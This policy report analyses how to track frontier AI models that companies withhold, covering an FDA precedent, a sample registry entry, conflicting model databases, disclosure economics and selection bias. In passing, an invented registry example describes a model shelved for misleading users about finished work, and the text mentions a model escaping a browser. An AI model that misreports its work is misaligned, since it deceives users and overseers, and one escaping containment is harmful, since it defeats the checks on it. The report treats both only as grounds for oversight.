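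The second precedent concerns refusals. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why. For decades it kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients had to rely on what the company announced. In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared 61 of them with the companies' announcements.

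- Companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and 13 more press releases matched none of the points in the letter.
- The letters made 687 separate points, and the announcements included 93 of them, or 14%.
- Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one of the matching announcements mentioned this.

This is the best available evidence of how a company's public explanation can differ from the full reasons for a refusal. A press release is much shorter than a regulator's letter and can't include every point, but the seven letters about deaths show that companies left out more than minor details. The closest equivalent for AI, METR's reading of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, covered one company and one estimate.

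The FDA began publishing the letters in July 2025, with more than 200 about drugs it had later approved. Readers could learn little from these about drugs that never reached the market. In September it added 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. It redacts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

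The analogy with AI is imperfect in several ways, most importantly because the FDA writes a letter only when a company has applied for approval. Developers of AI models in the United States don't apply to anyone, so for most withheld models no official has written down why they were withheld. A drug company that drops a drug before applying gets no letter either, and the trials database is then the main public record of the drug.

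A drug is also a fixed substance, while a developer can change a model several times between the first test and the launch. Trials measure outcomes that doctors broadly agree on, such as survival, but there is no such agreement on how much deception makes a model unfit for release. Publishing how a model escaped a browser might help someone hurt people, which is rarely a risk when publishing why a drug failed. Finally, journals could enforce registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials because drug companies and academics need journals, whereas AI developers can announce their results on their own websites.

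The timing does carry over. A registry of frontier models would be most useful if the company had to open an entry at an early and definite event, before it knew the test results. The start of internal deployment would be a better trigger than a planned release, because a company could avoid an entry by never setting a release date.

### A model entry for a decision to withhold

Suppose such a rule applies to the stronger variant of Model X. Staff start using it on 1 August, and the company opens an entry that only the regulator can see. On 1 September the company shelves the variant and must complete the entry within a few days. The public part appears 90 days after the decision, on 30 November. All the details below are invented.

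| Field | Public part | Regulator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Second variant of Model X, trained further from it | Version number and a hash of the weights |
| Planned step | General release in mid-September | The launch plan |
| Decision | Shelved | Alternatives considered, such as restricted access |
| Who can use it now | Company staff, for research only | Number of users and their tasks |
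| Dates | Internal use from 1 August; shelved on 1 September | Dates of the tests and of the decision memo |
| Who decided | The chief executive, on the safety committee's advice | Names and any dissent |
| Grounds | It misled users about finished work more often than company rules allow | 6% of test tasks, against 2% for Model X and a limit of 3% |
| Other reasons | The company states that cost played no part | Estimated running costs and revenue |
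| Checked by | An outside evaluator checked the test results but not the costs | The evaluator's report |
| Left out | The test questions, because developers could train on them | Nothing |
| Next update | 1 March, or earlier if anyone gets access | The same |

The entry answers the five questions and separates the company's statements from what others have checked. In the row on other reasons, the company must state whether cost played a part, and the regulator would have the cost estimates to check this answer against.

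The row on current users matters as much as the decision, because a company may still be using a model it doesn't sell to write its own code. If staff stopped using this variant in October, the company would update the entry then, and a reader in November would see both dates.

### Secrets, attackers, cost and false reassurance

Developers would object that even the existence of an unreleased model is a trade secret. McKernon and colleagues take this concern seriously, and add that sharing technical details could encourage competitors to race. Tiered access would protect most technical details, since the public part described above omits architecture, data and training compute. Delaying publication would address much of the remaining concern. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the press reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so if the entry for GPT-6.1 Astra had been published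 after 90 days, its successor would already have been on sale.

However, customers choosing a product or legislators voting on a bill might need the information before a 90-day delay ends. There is also no reason to delay once the press has reported the decision or the company has announced it, so the public part should then appear immediately.

The risk of attack is a better reason for secrecy than the risk of helping competitors. A database that described every unreleased model's most dangerous abilities and the security around its weights would be a prime target for foreign intelligence services. Hadfield and colleagues want the registry to be highly secure against hackers. Developers could also keep the most dangerous test results themselves and give the registry only a hash of the file, which an inspector could later use to confirm that the company had not changed it.

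A registry's cost depends mostly on whether officials only record entries or also test models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If each entry were updated twice a year, a small office could handle the reading even at the high end, which would mean 612 updates a year. Testing takes far more work. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that China's regulator struggled to keep up with its filings in 2024 and was considering closer checks on only the riskier models. Epoch AI warns that a compute threshold will catch many models unless lawmakers raise it over time.

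Aggregate figures would be the easiest option and the least revealing. A regulator might publish only that companies had opened 40 entries in a year, released 25 models and shelved six. This would show whether withholding was becoming common, which nobody outside the companies can tell today. But readers couldn't use the figures to answer any of the five questions about a particular model, and with so few frontier developers, the figures might not keep companies anonymous. If the count for a quarter were one, reporters would soon ask each company whether the model was theirs. Aggregates would work better for sensitive categories, such as models withheld because of biological risks, than for the registry as a whole.

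The hardest objection to answer is that people would read "registered" as "safe". Chinese products carry registration numbers, and users could reasonably take these as official approval, although officials there mainly check the content of the model's output. A registry that accepted every complete form would deserve even less trust. Officials could reduce the problem by labelling each field as self-reported, checked by an outsider or checked by the government, much as Epoch grades its estimates. They would also need to audit a sample of entries and fine companies for false or missing ones, which the American government failed to do for years with clinical trials.

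## Why the records disagree and what missing entries hide

A researcher who looked up Model X in every record would find dates from October of one year to June of the next, and all of them could be correct. The table applies if the company has signed the EU code, takes part in the federal review and doesn't offer the model in China, and if the 40 partners, some of them in Europe, use the model for their own work.

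| Record | First date for Model X | Status on that date | Stronger variant, shelved on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification (confidential) | By 29 October, previous year | In training | Listed only if trained from scratch, and never as shelved |
| Federal review (secret) | About 2 March | Under review | Listed only if the company had submitted it |
| California internal-use summary (confidential) | 31 March | In use by staff | Perhaps, as a risk from internal use |
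| California transparency report | 1 April | Deployed | Omitted |
| EU Model Report (confidential) | 1 April | On the EU market | Omitted |
| Launch announcement | 1 June | Generally available | Omitted |
| Epoch AI's database | 1 April or 1 June | Available to customers | Omitted unless somebody documents it |
| China's lists | None | Not listed | Omitted |

None of the eight records has to show that the company shelved the variant, so outsiders would learn of it only from the company or a leak.

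### Where the differences come from

The dates 1 April and 1 June differ because the sources define deployment differently. Californian and EU law count access for 40 partners as deployment, while the company's announcement marks the day anyone can sign up. Epoch AI's database can use the date of a model's publication, announcement or release, so two careful people could enter different days for Model X. If Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. A burst of new models every 1 July in the data would therefore be a result of this rule.

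A model can appear on one list and not another because the lists use different compute thresholds. Epoch AI places 33 models above 10^25 operations and gives numerical estimates for 25 of them. Only two of those estimates, for Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above California's threshold of 10^26. The other 23 models could be systemic-risk models in Europe without being frontier models in California.

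When a model's compute is close to a threshold, its entry can depend on a judgment. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Epoch still lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 operations because it performs better than Inflection-2, whose developer reported using that amount.

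Lists also differ in whether they count a family of models as one or many. Epoch does not count variants built on the same large model separately. In mid-2026, Reuel and colleagues had test results for 5,816 models, while Epoch's database held 3,545, although it goes back to before 2010 and covers many more fields. Part of the difference is probably that people publish scores for many versions of one model.

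One name can also cover two versions of a model. In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted in Willison (2025), Meta advertised a leaderboard score that belonged to "an experimental chat version". Anyone who combined that score with the released model's other results would be describing a model that nobody could download.

Confidentiality can make two true statements look contradictory. A Commission official said OpenAI had told the Commission about the Hugging Face intrusion before it became public. Brando Benifei, who handled the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Both can be right if the Commission kept the notice confidential.

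Later amendments make copies of the same document differ. OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after the release, so two researchers can quote it accurately but report different things.

Some disagreements are simply mistakes. Reuel and colleagues' study of inconsistent reporting gives the number of results in its system as 101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the text. The discrepancy doesn't affect the findings, but it would puzzle anyone who tried to reproduce the total.

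A summary can introduce an error that the full text doesn't contain, which may be how some accounts came to misdate the AI Office's first requests for information. The text of 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives 29 August as the day Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed the requests, but the page's short description gives it as the day the Commission sent them. The description also changes "OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others" to more than 30 companies including those three.

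### Discrepancies between public records

Epoch AI's entry for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth still lists the model as in training, which conflicts with press reports from 2025. In May, Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta had postponed the model to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, *The New York Times* then reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth, delayed it because of poor internal performance and stopped testing it. A Meta spokesperson said the company would keep releasing open models but added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically".

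Muse Spark was Meta's first new model after it reorganised its AI labs, according to *Life After Llama*, so Meta presumably never released Behemoth. The most likely cause of the discrepancy is that Epoch recorded the status in spring 2025 and did not update it. According to the press reports, Meta held Behemoth back because it performed poorly, so it is not an example of a model withheld for safety. A list of missed launch dates drawn from company statements would omit Behemoth, because Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

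Epoch AI's pages also define "frontier" inconsistently. *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was in the top 10 by training compute when it was released, but the guide to the same database's fields uses the top 5. An older copy of a page introducing the database also uses the top 5, while a later copy uses the top 10. Epoch seems to have widened the definition and missed a page. Its changelog records a clarification of the criterion in May 2025 but gives neither the old nor the new wording.

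According to the guide, 138 of 3,731 models are frontier models. Readers can download the data to work out which definition produces that number. The copy described in DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models* is unreliable for this purpose. It lists about 1,600 frontier models and 21,600 models in all, while DataHub's own summary puts the total at "over 2800". The larger counts may come from a program that counted lines of text instead of models, since a model's abstract or notes can run over several lines.

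The same Epoch guide contains an error about release status. It illustrates each field with Meta's Llama 2 70B, whose weights anyone can download. The guide lists the model's "Training code accessibility" as "Unreleased", which it defines to mean that the public cannot access the model. That definition probably belongs to the neighbouring field on model access. A researcher who followed it literally would count Llama 2 as withheld.

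### What silence means

Comparing records helps only when at least one of them has an entry. When none does, outsiders have to decide what to infer from a company's silence. Economists have studied this question for firms and investors. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that people can learn as much from silence as from an admission.

Their argument applies to a firm that may conceal what it knows but cannot lie about it. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) add two conditions: everybody knows that the firm always has the information, and disclosing it costs nothing. Suppose ten developers each measure their model's safety on a scale from 1 to 10, and each gets a different score.

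1. If all ten stay silent, customers assume the average, 5.5. Developers with a score of 6 or more publish it to avoid that assumption.
2. Customers now know that a silent developer has a score between 1 and 5, and assume 3. Those with 4 and 5 publish.
3. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the developer with 3 publishes.
4. The average of the last two is 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes. Only the developer with a score of 1 is still silent, and everybody knows its score.

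In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes customers with "extreme skepticism", who assume that a seller withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. The seller does best to disclose everything to such customers.

Frontier developers don't disclose everything, and outsiders may not know whether a firm has the information they want. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers this uncertainty as one reason firms can stay silent. If a system card omits a test, for example, readers may not know whether the developer ran it. They give silent developers some benefit of the doubt, so a developer with bad results can withhold them and be taken for one with no results.

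Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, works out how many can hide. Let p be the probability that a developer has no result, μ the average result and y the result below which developers stay silent. Then

p × (μ − y) = (1 − p) × ∫ F(x) dx

where F(x) is the share of results at or below x, and the integral runs from the lowest possible result up to y. If results are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the solution is

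y = 100 × √p ÷ (1 + √p)

If half of all developers have not run the test, those that have will hide any result below 41. The cutoff falls to 24 if one in ten has not run it, and to 9 if one in a hundred has not. If a rule made developers list every test they had run, even without the results, readers could almost always tell when a result had been withheld, and a missing result would be much more damaging to the developer.

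Developers can also stay silent because disclosure would harm them. Jiang presents an earlier model, by Robert Verrecchia, in which the firm certainly has the information but loses something by revealing it, for example because competitors learn from it. With results spread evenly as before, a loss equal to 10 points would keep every developer with a result below 20 silent. Developers with moderately bad results then have the same excuse for silence as those with terrible ones.

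CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses a further difficulty: a firm may be unsure what its audience wants to hear. News that a company has an unreleased model far stronger than its products, for example, might please investors but alarm a regulator. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company would regard it as good news.

Jiang also infers that firms are more likely to disclose bad news once some has come out from another source. This fits what happened in September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and the company confirmed it the same day. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that we can infer less from a company's silence when there are no press reports.

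### Putting a number on silence

How much silence should change an outsider's mind depends on how often companies with something to disclose would disclose it. Let p now be the probability, before considering the silence, that a company has a stronger unreleased model. Let d be the probability that a company with such a model would disclose it. By Bayes' rule,

P(model exists, given silence) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

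If 100 of 1,000 companies had a stronger unreleased model and one in ten of those disclosed it, 10 companies would announce their models and 990 would stay silent. Of the silent companies, 900 would have nothing to announce and 90, or about 9%, would have a hidden model. Outsiders would learn little from a company's silence, because it would lower the chance that the company had a hidden model only from 10% to about 9%.

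If 95% would disclose, only 5 of the 100 stay silent. Those 5 are about 0.6% of the 905 silent companies, so outsiders can be fairly confident that a silent company has no such model.

Nobody has measured d for AI developers. For comparison, drug companies issued press releases about 82% of the refusal letters that Lurie and colleagues studied. At that rate, the 10% would fall to about 2%. The rate for AI developers is probably much lower, because investors are usually waiting for a drug decision, whereas an AI company can keep quiet about a model nobody outside it has heard of.

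The starting probability also matters. Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, so a starting probability of 10% would be too low for either company. At 90%, even a disclosure rate of 95% would leave a 31% chance that a silent company had such a model.

### Estimating what two lists miss

The overlap between two incomplete lists can indicate how many models are on neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

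Suppose one list has 30 models, another has 20, and 12 models are on both. Together they contain 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different models. The first list includes 12 of the 20 models on the second, or 60%. If it also includes 60% of all models, its 30 entries imply a total of 50:

total ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ models on both = (30 × 20) ÷ 12 = 50

About 12 models would therefore be on neither list. Because the lists are so short, the standard error is about 6 models, so the true total could plausibly be 40 or 60.

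The estimate also depends on matching names correctly. If the researcher overlooked three of the 12 shared models because the lists named them differently, the overlap would fall to 9 and the estimate would rise from 50 to 67, even though there were no additional models.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a model more or less likely to be on the other. Lists of AI models often break this assumption because their compilers read the same announcements, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the two lists specialise in different models, for example American and Chinese ones, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

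A more serious limit is that the estimate misses models that could not be on either list. Epoch AI, for example, adds only models whose existence somebody has documented. If companies had ten more models that they had never mentioned to anyone, the true total would be 60, but both lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 50. It would be 50 even with a hundred secret models.

More lists compiled from public sources don't help researchers estimate how many models only their developers' staff can use. To find models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI searched recent releases by leading developers, the top of benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. A staff-only model would normally be in none of these places. Researchers would need a list that could include these models, such as the EU's notifications or the records of companies that supply computing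 power.

### Selection in studies of release decisions

Missing entries also distort studies of the models that outsiders know about. Suppose companies planned 100 releases and safety tests stopped 20 of them, but the public heard about only two of the 20. A researcher studying how often safety tests stop a release would find 80 releases and two cancellations, and calculate a rate of 2.4% (2 ÷ 82) instead of the true 20%.

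The researcher could correct for this by assuming that the public hears about one cancellation in ten, which gives the right answer here. Assuming one in two would give 4 ÷ 84, or 4.8%. Because the result depends almost entirely on the assumption, an honest study would report the whole range of results.

The known cancellations are also unlikely to be typical. A company has more reason to announce that a model was too dangerous than that it was mediocre, and worried employees are more likely to leak the dangerous cases. Reports of mediocre models do get out, as with Behemoth, but probably less often. If so, studies of known cases underestimate how often companies cancel releases and overestimate how often safety is the reason.

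Studies limited to released models can miss problems in the models that companies withhold. If a company withholds every model that misleads users on more than 3% of test tasks, all its system cards will show rates of 3% or less. A graph of the published rates could stay flat for years while more and more models failed the test. The flat line would show that the company was applying its limit, but readers could mistake it for evidence that the tendency to mislead users was under control.

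Selection can even make unrelated qualities appear related. Suppose usefulness and safety are unrelated across all the models a company builds, and the company shelves those that do badly on both. Any released model that does badly on one must then do better on the other. Someone who studied only the released models would conclude that making a model more useful makes it less safe.

Researchers can see some of this selection in public data. Epoch AI has training compute figures for only 38% of the models it tracks, and these are not a random sample because developers of closed models seldom publish the figure. In the index by Wan and colleagues, companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than the rest, partly because of the effort they put in. But companies with little to show may also be less willing to prepare a report, so requiring one from every company might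 not raise scores by the same amount.

### Rules for using the data

Four habits prevent most of these mistakes.

1. **Date each claim.** Record both the day the claim was true and the day someone last checked it. Epoch AI's pages variously put its database at over two thousand, 3,545 and 3,731 models, and each figure was presumably right when Epoch wrote it. "In training as of April 2025" would have been a correct entry for Behemoth, and it would still be correct today.

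2. **Name the source, and trace it back.** Analytics India Magazine and BusinessGhana both report that Meta delayed Behemoth because of its internal performance, but both rely on *The New York Times*, so together they count as one source. The entry should also give the exact version of the model and the definition behind words such as "deployed" and "frontier".

3. **Separate "not reported" from "did not happen".** A yes-or-no field for "release cancelled" forces the researcher to enter "no" for every company that has kept quiet. Three values work better: reported, denied by the company, and no report found. The last should come with a date and the places searched. Where the law requires no report, as with a shelved model in California, the entry should mention that too, because silence then carries little information.

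4. **Keep old versions of pages.** A researcher who had saved only AI21 Labs' 2025 disclosures would conclude that the company had never published its training compute, which it had put at 6 × 10^23 operations the year before.
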